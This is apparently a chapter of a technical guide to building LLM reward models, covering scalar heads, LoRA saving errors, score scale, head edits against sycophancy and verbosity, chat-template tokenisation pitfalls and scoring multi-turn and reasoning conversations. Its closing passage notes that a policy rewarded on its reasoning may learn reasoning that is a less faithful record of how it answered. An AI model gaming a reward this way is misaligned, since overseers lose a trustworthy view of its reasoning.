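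### Heads that nobody trained or saved

A random head causes no error, and its scores look normal. They have a spread near 1, differ between responses, and repeat exactly when the same loaded model scores the same text again. Accuracy on preference pairs would average 50 percent over many random heads, but a single head's accuracy can be somewhat above or below that, for instance because its direction happens to correlate with length.

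The usual sign of trouble is a warning at loading time that the checkpoint lacks some weights. A reply in the forum thread *Model weights warning while loading any model from HuggingFace models* explains that the library has initialised those weights at random and the model needs training. This is normal when a developer first turns a language model into a reward model, but if the head's weights are missing when someone loads a finished reward model, the scores are worthless. A warning about the head can also be harmless. A reply in *Some weights of the model checkpoint at Ray2333/GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg were not used* explains that the model's code loads the checkpoint twice and triggers a warning because it doesn't use the head the first time.

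By default, LoRA saves only the small matrices it adds, so it does not save the new head. The *PEFT documentation*, for Hugging Face's LoRA library, tells users to list such a layer under `modules_to_save`. Otherwise, every later load will create a different random head. The *Transformers documentation* explains that listed layers train in full alongside the added matrices. For reward models, the current guide to TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with preferences and rewards, recommends `modules_to_save=["score"]`. PEFT adds the head to this list automatically if the user sets the task type to sequence classification, but not if it is set to ordinary language modelling.

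This mistake is hard to notice because training can look successful. A frozen random head still passes gradients to the LoRA matrices, which learn to represent quality along its direction, so loss falls and accuracy rises. The failure appears only after a reload, when a new random head replaces the one the backbone adapted to. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/64, or 0.016, so a learned gap of 2 points along the old direction contributes about 0.03 points along the new one, and the rest of the new score is noise.

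The saved files should contain a weight for the score layer, and the model should give the same scores when loaded in two fresh processes with different random seeds. Using the same seed both times can hide a missing weight, because it may recreate the same random head.

The head can also have the wrong number of outputs. The default sequence-classification head in Transformers has two, but a user in the forum thread *Training RewardTrainer* expected a reward model to have one and was puzzled. If the loss averages over all outputs, the code trains two separate scores without raising an error. TRL now sets the number to one automatically, but a hand-written script has to set it explicitly.

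### One score or several ratings

Some reward models are designed to have several outputs. With $k$ outputs, the weight vector becomes a matrix with $k$ rows, and each row is trained to predict one kind of rating. The HelpSteer2 dataset has human ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has an output for each. ArmoRM, one of two models that Nadaf (2026) examined in *reward-lens*, has 19 outputs. The loss for a rating $y_j$ is typically the squared error, $(w_j \cdot h + b_j - y_j)^2$.

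Unlike preference pairs, ratings fix the reward's zero and unit, because both come from the rating scale, and they give the bias a gradient. The drawback, which Ziegler and colleagues ran into, is that people are less consistent when they give absolute scores. A model trained on ratings also learns how strictly its particular annotators rated.

To rank responses or train a policy, a developer still has to combine the outputs. Fixed weights $\alpha_j$ give

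$$\sum_j \alpha_j (w_j \cdot h + b_j) = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_j w_j\Big) \cdot h + \sum_j \alpha_j b_j,$$

which is a single linear head again. The separate ratings still affect what the backbone learns, and the developer can change the weights later, for example to penalise verbosity, without retraining. But the combined score is no more flexible than an ordinary one.

ArmoRM avoids this limit with a gating network that computes the weights from the prompt, so the combined direction $\sum_j \alpha_j(x)\,w_j$ can differ between prompts. If one output rated brevity and another rated thoroughness, the gate could give more weight to brevity for a user who wants a short answer and to thoroughness for a user who wants a long one. This works without a product in the hidden state. However, the combined score no longer has a fixed meaning across prompts, because the weights on the ratings change.

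Software more often supports a single output than several. For example, NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* covers only Bradley-Terry models trained on two completions per prompt, even though the company also built the Nemotron model, which outputs five ratings.

### The zero and the unit of a score

Retraining the same model on pairs of responses shows how arbitrary the zero point of its scores is. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, each with four random seeds. The table gives the mean score and the accuracy on their validation data, with the standard deviation across seeds.

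| Model size | Mean score | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 62.8 ± 0.2 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 66.9 ± 0.3 |
| 6.9B | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 68.9 ± 0.4 |

For the 2.8B model, changing the seed typically moved the mean score by more than 2 points and accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point.

Huang and colleagues set the zero point of the scores after training, using the same rule as Stiennon and colleagues and shifting the scores with the head's bias. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a way to do this during training, with a penalty equal to the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair. Eisenstein and colleagues proposed the penalty in 2023. It is off by default in TRL, and the recommended coefficient is 0.01.

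These two methods don't do the same thing. If a pair's scores are $m + g/2$ and $m - g/2$, with midpoint $m$ and gap $g$, the penalty is

$$0.01 \times (2m)^2 = 0.04\,m^2.$$

The penalty depends only on the midpoint of the two scores. For scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.06 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.20. Adding 100 to both scores raises the penalty to 410 but doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. The penalty therefore pulls each prompt's midpoint, and with it the prompt offset, towards zero, whereas shifting the bias moves all prompts by the same amount. Pulling the offsets towards zero should make the value function's task easier in PPO, but it could harm filtering across prompts, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that prompt offsets carried useful information on HelpSteer.

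Neither method changes the unit of the score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 point means a preference probability of 73 percent for any model. People will actually prefer the higher-scored response 73 percent of the time only if the model is well calibrated. Huang and colleagues found that larger gaps went with higher accuracy, but their models were still poorly calibrated on varied validation data.

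The unit of the score can differ greatly between models with different kinds of heads. Nadaf measured the score gap between preferred and dispreferred responses on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. For helpfulness pairs, the mean size of the gap was 6.4 points in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a single output, and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Under the Bradley-Terry model, gaps of these sizes correspond to probabilities of 99.8 and 52 percent that the higher-scored response is preferred. Yet the two models were about equally accurate on a smaller diagnostic set, at 93.5 and 94.2 percent. Nadaf's library averages ArmoRM's 19 output directions by default, so the 0.08 may not exactly match the gap in the gated model's scores.

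Averaging the raw scores of two such models would give ArmoRM almost no influence on the result. To combine them, a developer should first standardise each model's scores or convert them to ranks within a prompt. Scale also matters when one model replaces the other during policy training. The objective weighs the reward against $\beta$ times the drift from the starting policy, so making the rewards 80 times smaller has the same effect as making $\beta$ 80 times larger.

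### Keeping the language-modelling layer

A developer can also keep the output layer and attach the scalar head beside it. Yang and colleagues proposed this in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), which introduced the GRM series of reward models. One version of their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

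where the first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, the second is the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen response, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. Both layers use the same hidden states. The concern is that early gradients, which pass through a random head, may damage what the language model has learned. The next-token loss limits that damage, and the output layer is no longer needed for scoring once training ends.

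An earlier example is the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. They also kept the language-modelling loss, and their head was even smaller than a standard one, with a single gain and a single bias applied to the outputs of the existing output layer. Lambert notes that joint training of this kind did not become the default.

Later evidence leaves it unclear whether the extra loss helps. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on 967 pairs, each with a good response and a similar but flawed one. A GRM model built on Llama 3.2 3B scored the good response higher in 74.2 percent of pairs, and a Skywork model of the same size and family did so in 82.8 percent. When the flawed response had lost its appropriate caveats, the GRM model was correct only 21.4 percent of the time. The two models had different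 training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retained layer, but it does suggest that keeping the layer doesn't reliably protect against such flaws.

The method may also preserve inherited values that a developer would rather lose, a possibility that the results of Christian and colleagues already raised.

### The head as one direction in hidden-state space

Geometrically, $w$ is a direction. The score depends on how far the hidden state extends along it, and a change at right angles to it has no effect. Nadaf uses this to trace where a score comes from. In a transformer, each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add their outputs to a running vector, so the score splits into a sum:

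$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \big(w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b,$$

with the effect of the final normalisation folded into $w$. Projecting the running vector onto $w$ after each layer also shows how the gap between two responses develops. In the Skywork model, the gap first reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64 and 78 percent of the way through, with much more variation between pairs.

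Nadaf's own experiment indicates that the sum doesn't show which parts of the backbone matter. He replaced the output of each of the 64 parts with its output for the dispreferred response, ran the model again and measured the change in the score. For a helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last feed-forward part made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first feed-forward part changed the score by 30.3 points. Across three pairs per model, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs are too few to establish the size of the correlation, but the pattern is plausible because late layers put the score in a form the head can use, and every later layer depends on the early ones.

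Nadaf also compared $w$ with directions for six concepts. In the Skywork model, all six raised the score, including confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. The directions probably share some broader property of the text, so it would be risky to conclude that the model rewards hedging.

The *HARVE* team edited the head directly. For each reward model, they picked the three or four types of flaw in legal and compliance answers that it handled worst, and collected training pairs where it preferred the flawed response. The average difference between the flawed and the good hidden state gave one direction per type. If $P$ projects onto the space that these directions span, the new head is

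$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, movement along those directions no longer affects the score. The selected values were all higher, from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edit turns the original reward for these features into a penalty. At 2.5, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the original reward.

On the targeted types of flaw, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than with the better of two fine-tuning baselines. The backbone stayed the same, so its hidden states must already have contained information that the original head used badly. This gives some support for changing only the head, at least when the backbone has already had full preference training.

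The effects elsewhere were mixed. Liu and colleagues write that all eight models improved on the other types of flaw, but their results table shows five gains and three losses, with the largest loss being 1.9 points. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, the average score rose for seven of the eight models. Those averages can hide trade-offs. The GRM model's score rose from 31.8 to 64.3 percent on chat but fell from 36.2 to 28.9 percent on mathematics. RM-Bench was not a fully independent test, because the team took it into account when choosing $\alpha$.

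They did not train any policy with the edited models, but a follow-up with the same first author, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), did. *BiasReducer* prepares a set of head edits for named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it applies the edits for the attributes that most influence the scores on that dataset, without needing to know which responses people preferred. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and 18.0 points on a set of human comparisons where style and preference conflict.

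They then used one edited reward model, built on Mistral 7B, for best-of-n selection and for GRPO training of two small policies. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the edited rewards reduced unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy at comparable quality. This is better evidence than benchmark accuracy alone. However, this reward model gained the most on the style-conflict set (35.8 points), so the benefit for others could well be smaller.

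## Turning a conversation into one token sequence

A reward model's score depends on every token in the sequence, so two programs that convert the same conversation into different tokens can get different scores from the same model. Most of the conversion happens inside library calls, and most mistakes in it raise no error.

Models with the same base can use different formats. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which both come from Mistral 7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message and nothing in front of the assistant's answer, while Zephyr-7B starts every message with a marker for its role.

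### How a template runs

A chat template is a small program in Jinja, a templating language with a Python-like syntax. According to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, the tokenizer stores it in its `chat_template` attribute, so it normally comes with the model's files. The template takes the messages and a few settings and returns one string, which the tokenizer converts into token numbers.

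The template of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which appears in full in Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a page about TRL, has three steps:

1. If the first message isn't a system message, write a default one.
2. For each message, write a marker that opens it, the role, a newline, the text, an end marker and another newline.
3. If the caller asked for a generation prompt, write the opening of an assistant message.

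The layout in step 2 is ChatML (Chat Markup Language), which PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* attributes to OpenAI. The template's loop writes the second newline after every message, including the last, so a finished Qwen2 conversation ends with a newline rather than the end marker.

A template produces text, and its markers become single tokens only if the tokenizer has entries for them. This matters when a developer borrows a template. For example, Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* notes that the Llama 3 base models have no prompt format of their own. If a developer gives one of them Qwen's template, which uses ChatML markers, and changes nothing else, the tokenizer has no entries for those markers and splits each one into several pieces of punctuation and letters.

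TRL's `clone_chat_template` function handles this case. According to Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, it copies the template, adds the missing tokens to the tokenizer, enlarges the model's embedding matrix to match, and sets the same end-of-sequence token in the tokenizer and model. The new embedding rows still need training.

### One exchange in three formats

Suppose a user asks "What color is the sky?" and the model answers "It is blue." The table lists every token of this exchange in three formats. The first column uses Qwen2's template and tokenizer. The other two use Llama 3's tokenizer, which adds a start marker before plain text by default. The sign ␣ marks a space that is part of the token.

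| Part | ChatML (Qwen2) | Llama 3 headers | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of sequence | nothing | start marker | start marker |
| Default system message | opening marker, `system`, newline, `You`, `␣are`, `␣a`, `␣helpful`, `␣assistant`, `.`, end marker, newline | nothing | nothing |
| Opening of the question | opening marker, `user`, newline | header-start marker, `user`, header-end marker, double newline | double newline, `Human`, `:` |
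| Question | `What`, `␣color`, `␣is`, `␣the`, `␣sky`, `?` | `What`, `␣color`, `␣is`, `␣the`, `␣sky`, `?` | `␣What`, `␣color`, `␣is`, `␣the`, `␣sky`, `?` fused with a double newline |
| Close of the question | end marker, newline | end-of-turn marker | nothing further |
| Opening of the answer | opening marker, `assistant`, newline | header-start marker, `assistant`, header-end marker, double newline | `Assistant`, `:` |
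| Answer | `It`, `␣is`, `␣blue`, `.` | `It`, `␣is`, `␣blue`, `.` | `␣It`, `␣is`, `␣blue`, `.` |
| Close of the answer | end marker, newline | end-of-turn marker | nothing |
| Number of tokens | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| **Last token** | **newline** | **end-of-turn marker** | **full stop** |

Llama 3 has two end markers that a developer could confuse. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines one as the end of a message in a turn and the other as the end of the whole text. The template ends a finished answer with the end-of-turn marker and adds nothing after it.

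The Llama 3 tokenizer encodes the double newline after a header as one token and a single newline as a different token. Meta's *model cards and prompt formats* states that any newlines in the format must be present in the text passed to the tokenizer. A hand-written version with only one newline looks nearly the same on screen but puts the wrong token before every message.

The plain format marks roles with ordinary words, so any tokenizer can handle it and it needs no new embeddings. Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset of human preferences uses this format, and an older Hugging Face guide used that dataset as its example for reward modelling. The format's weakness is that the head has to compute the score from whatever token ends the response, which could be a full stop, a closing bracket or half a word if the policy reached its length limit. Appending the tokenizer's end-of-text marker solves this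 and makes the sequence 17 tokens long.

Qwen2's final newline is a reasonable place to read a score because it comes after everything else, but it is easy to lose. Many programs call `strip()` to remove stray whitespace from text. Calling it on the rendered string removes the newline, leaving 30 tokens with the end marker last. If the reward model was trained on all 31 tokens, its score was never read at the end marker during training.

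Other templates end differently. For a finished conversation, the Phi-3 template in Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* writes an end marker, a newline and then an end-of-text marker. A scoring program that assumes one particular ending will fail on model families whose templates use another.

### What a template adds unasked

11 of the 31 tokens in the ChatML column come from a default system message, which the template adds when the conversation has none. Qwen2's default is "You are a helpful assistant." Qwen2.5's is longer and also names Qwen and its developer, Alibaba Cloud. Qwen removed the default starting with Qwen3. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* notes that the model can still name its creator without it. The original Qwen3 template also puts an empty reasoning block before a final answer that has no reasoning text. The same two messages therefore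 produce a different sequence in each of the three generations.

A developer's system message replaces Qwen2's default. If that message is empty, the template still writes the frame around it: the opening marker, `system`, a newline, the end marker and another newline. The exchange above would then have 25 tokens, compared with 31 with the default. Removing the system message entirely would reduce it to 20 tokens, but that requires editing the template.

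Some additions change over time. Meta's example prompt for Llama 3.1 has a system message that begins with the model's knowledge cutoff and "Today Date: 23 July 2024". If a template takes the date from the computer's clock, a reward model receives a slightly different sequence for the same conversation each day. Passing in a fixed date, ideally one that occurred in training, prevents this. Docs.rs' *hf chat template* documents a Rust library that runs these templates and has a clock fixed to one moment so that tests always give the same output.

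Added text can change the ranking of two responses to a prompt, even though both get the same addition. The backbone processes each response in the context of everything before it, so a system message can raise one response's score more than the other's, rather than only changing the prompt offset they share. A default system message is harmless if training and scoring both include it. Problems arise when a developer trains through the template but scores with a hand-written format that omits the default, or upgrades to a tokenizer whose template has a different one.

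### Generation prompt off

When a policy is about to write, its input has to end with the opening of an assistant message. Without that, Hugging Face warns, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A reward model scores an answer that is already there, so the generation prompt should be off, both in training and in scoring. Leaving it on opens a second, empty answer after the first:

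| Template | Correct ending | Ending with the generation prompt on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | `.`, end marker, newline | `.`, end marker, newline, opening marker, `assistant`, newline |
| Llama 3 | `.`, end-of-turn marker | `.`, end-of-turn marker, header-start marker, `assistant`, header-end marker, double newline |
| Phi-3 | `.`, end marker, newline, end-of-text marker | `.`, end marker, newline, assistant marker, newline |

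Leaving the generation prompt on lengthens the Llama 3 sequence from 21 tokens to 25 and changes its last token. Phi-3's template writes the end-of-text marker only when the generation prompt is off, so the same mistake removes that marker as well as adding tokens. Qwen2's sequence grows from 31 tokens to 34, but it ends in a newline either way, so a test that checks only the last token would pass. The hidden state at the new final newline is still the wrong one to score, because it is computed at the point where a new answer would begin. Checking the last two tokens or the total length catches the error.

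The setting has no effect with templates that put nothing before the assistant's answer, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct's. A developer who tests scoring code on such a model can miss the mistake and then repeat it with Llama 3.

The problem most likely comes from code written for generation. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline turns the generation prompt on by default. If the last message comes from the assistant, the pipeline instead uses `continue_final_message`, which removes the tokens after the message's text so that the model can continue it. In a scoring program, this would cut the Qwen2 sequence to 29 tokens and the Llama 3 sequence to 20, both ending in the full stop. Requesting both settings at once raises an error.

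The assistant's opening can also appear in the sequence twice. This happens if a program renders the prompt with the generation prompt on and then appends a complete assistant message, which has its own opening. With Qwen2, the tokens before the answer become opening marker, `assistant`, newline, opening marker, `assistant`, newline. The sequence still ends correctly, so the duplicate is visible only in the middle.

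### Special tokens added once

Templates normally include every special token a conversation needs. Many tokenizers also add a start marker whenever they process text, because ordinary text has none. If a program renders a conversation to a string and then tokenises it with default settings, the sequence can therefore begin with two start markers. The Llama 3 example would then have 22 tokens, beginning with start marker, start marker, header-start marker, `user`, and its last token would be unchanged.

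To avoid this, Hugging Face suggests either letting `apply_chat_template` render and tokenise in one call or setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenising the string separately. Both methods rely on the template to supply the marker, and some templates don't. Skywork removed the start marker from the templates of its first two reward models to prevent duplicates, and told users not to rely on `apply_chat_template` to add it. Both methods therefore leave the marker out for those models.

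The table shows how many start markers each method produces with a tokenizer that adds one by default.

| Method | Template includes the marker | Template leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Render and tokenise in one call | 1 | 0 |
| Render to text, then tokenise with default settings | 2 | 1 |
| Render to text, then tokenise with `add_special_tokens=False` | 1 | 0 |
| Render to text, remove a leading start marker, then tokenise with default settings | 1 | 1 |

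The last method is the only one that gives a single marker with both kinds of template. The code on Skywork's model card for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B uses it. After rendering both conversations to text, the code checks that the tokenizer has a start marker, since Qwen's has none. It then removes the marker from any text that begins with it, and tokenises the result. The code on another reward model's Hugging Face card renders and tokenises in one call, with a comment that anyone who separates the steps should remove the duplicate marker.

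These cards show that the general rule helps little without the details of a particular model. The code on a reward model's card is the best guide to what its developers intended, although it doesn't prove that their training code did the same.

Duplicate markers can also occur at the end of the sequence, where they matter more directly because the score comes from there. Some tokenizers add an end-of-sequence token automatically, and some scripts append one. Qwen uses the marker that closes a message as its end-of-sequence token, so appending it to a rendered Qwen2 conversation produces `.`, end marker, newline, end marker. If a script appends Llama 3's end-of-text marker to a Llama 3 conversation, the sequence ends with the end-of-turn marker followed by the end-of-text marker. In both cases, the score comes from a token that the template never puts last.

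### Prompt and response joined before tokenising

Preference datasets often store the prompt and the two responses in separate columns. Tokenising each column and concatenating the results can produce different tokens from tokenising the joined text. A tokenizer merges characters that often occur together, so the tokens on each side of a boundary can depend on the text across it.

In the plain format, suppose the prompt ends with `Assistant:` and a space, and the response begins with `It`. Tokenising them together gives `Assistant`, `:`, `␣It`, while tokenising them separately gives `Assistant`, `:`, `␣`, `It`. The text is identical, but separate tokenisation makes the full sequence 17 tokens long instead of 16, and `It` has a different embedding row from `␣It`. Similarly, the tokenizer merges the question mark before the answer with the double newline that follows, but keeps it as a separate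 token if the program tokenises the question on its own.

Hugging Face's plain-text examples put the space at the start of the response, as in the prompt "The sky is" and the chosen completion " blue." Tokenizing the two together or separately then usually gives the same tokens, because the tokenizer attaches a space to the word after it.

Chat markers prevent most merging. The tokenizer first cuts the text at its special tokens and processes the pieces between them separately, so nothing can merge with a marker. In ChatML, however, a newline stands between the assistant's role and the response. If the response itself begins with a newline, joint tokenisation fuses the two:

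- Tokenised together: `assistant`, double newline, `It`
- Tokenised separately: `assistant`, newline, newline, `It`

Rendering messages separately causes larger errors than tokenising them separately. Suppose a program passes the user's message through Qwen2's template in one call and the assistant's message in another. The template adds a default system message whenever the first message in a call is not a system message, so it adds one both times. The result contains a system message, the question, a second system message and the answer, with 42 tokens instead of 31. Llama 3's template writes its start marker before the first message in each call, so the same mistake puts a second start marker in the middle of the conversation.

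Hugging Face warns about misplaced system prompts of this kind and recommends using a TRL helper function, which handles the prompt and completion together, instead of calling the tokenizer's template directly. It also notes that current versions of TRL's reward trainer apply the template automatically to datasets of messages.

Training a standard reward model does not require the boundary between prompt and response, which supervised fine-tuning often needs so that its loss covers only the response. The Bradley-Terry loss uses one score per conversation, so the program can render the full list of messages in one call and tokenise the result as a whole. This may be why an older version of the TRL documentation recommended explicit prompts for preference data in general but implicit ones for reward modelling. With an implicit prompt, the chosen and rejected columns each contain the complete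 conversation.

TRL's `extract_prompt`, documented in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, separates the prompt from such columns by taking the longest beginning that the two conversations share. For lists of messages, it compares whole messages, so the split falls between them. For plain strings, the shared beginning can extend into the responses. If one answer is "It is blue." and the other "It is black.", both begin with "It is bl", and the split lands in the middle of a word. The parts then have to be joined again before tokenising, because tokenising them separately doesn't produce the original tokens.

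### The same rendering for both responses

The Bradley-Terry loss rewards anything that separates chosen from rejected responses, including formatting, so a difference that affects only one side gives the model a direct clue to the label. A mistake that affects both responses in a pair equally at least avoids this problem.

Suppose the chosen responses come from a database of complete messages and the rejected ones from a script that omits the end marker. With Qwen2's template, every chosen sequence ends with the end marker and a newline, while every rejected one ends with the last word or punctuation mark of the response. If a model learns only to score the first kind of ending 5 points higher, its loss is 0.007 on every pair. Its accuracy is 100 percent on both the training data and held-out data from the same script. When every response has a proper ending, the model can't distinguish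 between them and its accuracy falls to chance.

Real differences tend to be smaller and harder to see. A toy example in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* has the prompt "The sun is", the chosen completion "in the sky." and the rejected completion " in the sea." Only the rejected completion begins with a space, so joining the strings gives "The sun isin the sky." for the chosen version and "The sun is in the sea." for the rejected one. If one source of responses in a large dataset has lost its leading spaces, and annotators usually preferred that source, the reward model can learn to favour words that run together.

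Trailing spaces, different line endings, and system messages stored with only one of the responses can all have the same effect. It is safest to clean both responses with the same function, attach them to the same list of prompt messages, and render both with the same template and settings. Some differences should stay, though. If a policy stopped mid-sentence because it reached its length limit, the annotator may have rejected the response for that reason, and the cut-off is visible in the text. The developer still has to decide whether such responses get an end marker, and apply the same rule to chosen and rejected ones.

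Comparing the two token lists for a few pairs exposes most of these errors. The lists should match up to the start of the response, and again in the tokens the template adds after it. For the responses "It is blue." and "It is green." in Qwen2's format, both lists have 31 tokens and differ only at the 28th.

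## Scoring multi-turn, tool-using and reasoning conversations

A reward model returns one score for a conversation, however many turns it has. In the usual training data, the chosen and rejected conversations are identical up to the last assistant message, so the score measures the quality of that message given the history.

A high score at the end of a conversation is not evidence that the earlier turns were good. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy, asks for a curry recipe and gets a poor one, then asks for a dessert, and one of the two candidate answers is almond cake. The allergy should lower the almond cake's score. The poor curry recipe doesn't separate the candidates, because both conversations contain it. If it lowers both scores equally, it only changes the prompt offset, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. The "prompt" here is the whole history before the candidate answer.

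### Comparing whole conversations

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, built training pairs that differ over several turns. They took the opening of an existing conversation and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it in two branches, playing both user and assistant for up to five more turns. In the chosen branch, the assistant answers the user's message. In the rejected branch, it invents a related but different request, which does not appear in the transcript, and answers that instead, so each reply reads well but doesn't answer the user.

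One study trained two reward models from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the first on about 73,000 Skywork pairs and the second on those plus 31,000 new pairs. In test conversations, each model picked the best of 2, 4 or 8 candidate answers at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the conversations produced with the second model. The second model also scored slightly higher on RewardBench, which is mostly single-turn, at 87.2 percent compared with 85.7 percent.

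The result is encouraging, but Gemini generated the new data and also judged the outcome. Both models trained for 2,500 steps in batches of 64, so the first went through its data about 2.2 times and the second about 1.5 times. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on more varied pairs.

In such pairs, the simulated user writes different follow-up messages in each branch, so a reward model trained on them scores everything after the shared opening, including the user's messages. The model could learn that complaints from the user signal a bad conversation. That would help it rate finished conversations, but it wouldn't help it choose the next answer, because the user hasn't reacted yet.

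The labelling instructions have to match the intended use. *DistressBench* (2026), which grades crisis-support conversations with rubrics instead of a reward model, by default credits a criterion only if the final answer meets it. Crediting criteria met at any turn marked another 13.5 percent as met, and agreement with clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians were told to grade the final turn, so the drop doesn't show that the final turn is the right thing to grade. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, compares individual turns and entire conversations separately.

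### Scoring every assistant turn

A developer may want a score for each answer in a conversation, for example to find where it went wrong. Suppose the conversation from the previous section continues after "It is blue." with two more exchanges. The user asks "And at night?" and the model answers "It is black." The user then asks "And on Mars?" and the model answers "It is red."

A reward model can score each assistant message in a three-exchange conversation in two ways. The first is to run the model three times, on the first exchange, the first two and all three, and read the score at the end of each sequence. The second is to run it once on the full conversation and apply the scalar head at the end of each assistant message. Llama 3's format ends user and assistant messages with the same end-of-turn marker, so for the second method the program has to select the three markers, out of six,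 that end assistant messages.

The three passes process 21, 39 and 57 tokens, or 117 in total, while the single pass processes 57. For $n$ exchanges of equal length, separate passes process $(n+1)/2$ times as many tokens as a single pass, or 10.5 times as many for 20 exchanges.

With causal attention, the hidden state at position 21 depends only on the first 21 tokens. If those tokens are the same in both sequences, both methods give the same score, apart from rounding. The scores differ for an encoder, whose early positions also depend on later messages, and for a template that renders a message differently once another follows it. Phi-3's template, for instance, writes its end-of-text marker only after the last message, so the longer sequence lacks the token where a separate pass reads the first score.

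Even correctly computed scores are hard to compare between turns. Let $x_t$ be the history before answer $a_t$. The score $r(x_t, a_t)$ includes an offset $c(x_t)$ that training on final-turn pairs never fixes. If the three answers score 2.0, −1.0 and 3.0, the second may still be the best possible answer to its question. Adding up the scores doesn't help. For two conversations that diverge after the first user message, the difference between their sums includes

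$$c(x_2) - c(x_2') + c(x_3) - c(x_3'),$$

where $x_2'$ and $x_3'$ are the second conversation's histories. Only the first offset cancels.

One remedy is to sample other answers to the same history and measure how far the actual answer scores above or below their average. Another is to train on ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to match each prompt's mean score to its mean human rating. In selection across prompts, the chosen responses had ratings 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than with the same training without that target. However, their prompts had only one turn, and ratings of individual turns may be unreliable. When clinicians labeled each turn for *DistressBench*, their agreement had a kappa of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for final-turn labels on the same conversations.

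### Reasoning text in earlier turns

Many recent models write a block of reasoning before their answer. Qwen3's original template removes these blocks from earlier turns, so scoring all turns in one pass no longer gives the same results as scoring each turn in a separate pass. In the code Hugging Face reproduces, the template first finds the last user message. For assistant messages before that point, it writes only the answer. For later ones, it includes the reasoning block if the message has reasoning text or is the last in the conversation.

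Answers without reasoning are affected too, because the empty reasoning block before a final answer disappears when the user replies. The block has four tokens: an opening marker, a double newline, a closing marker and another double newline. The table shows the position of the token where each method reads the score, which is the end-of-turn marker for Llama 3 and the final newline for Qwen3.

| Answer | Llama 3, separate passes | Llama 3, one pass | Qwen3, separate passes | Qwen3, one pass |
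|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is blue." | 21 | 21 | 24 | 20 |
| "It is black." | 39 | 39 | 42 | 38 |
| "It is red." | 57 | 57 | 60 | 60 |

For Qwen3, only the third score is the same under both methods. If the first answer included 300 tokens of reasoning, a separate pass would score it with that reasoning, while the single pass would score it without. Separate passes are safer with this template because they format each answer the way final answers were formatted in the reward model's training.

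Removing old reasoning is acceptable in itself, since the input to a policy that uses the same template also omits its earlier reasoning. It causes problems when software relies on earlier tokens staying the same after a message is added. TRL therefore has a patched Qwen3 template that always writes the reasoning block, which makes the three reading positions 24, 46 and 68 under both methods. But a reward model trained with the original template had no reasoning blocks in its training histories, so switching templates only at scoring time creates a format mismatch.

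Developers may not notice such a switch. According to Hugging Face, TRL automatically uses the patched template for GRPO with tools and for one type of supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face doesn't list reward-model training among these cases, so a policy and a reward model built on the same Qwen3 checkpoint could receive different renderings of the same conversation. The original Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 templates contain the same condition as Qwen3's.

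A simple test is to render a conversation, add a user message and an answer, and render it again. The second token list should begin with the first. The test is worth repeating with a tool result as the added message. TRL's definition of a prefix-preserving template covers only tool results, so a template could meet it and still render earlier messages differently when a new user message is added.

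### Whether to show the reasoning

The reward model could also score the final answer with its reasoning removed. This is the natural choice if annotators saw only the answer, because they didn't judge the reasoning. Removing the reasoning also shortens the input and stops the reward model from using its presence to predict the label, which could happen if, for example, most chosen responses come from a reasoning model and most rejected ones don't. With Qwen3, deleting the reasoning from the messages isn't enough, because the template still adds the empty reasoning block before the last answer.

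The main argument for including the reasoning is that it can reveal errors that don't show in the answer, such as a wrong method that happens to reach a correct result. But a policy trained on the scores also learns to write reasoning that gets high scores. That reasoning may then become a less faithful record of how the policy reached its answer.

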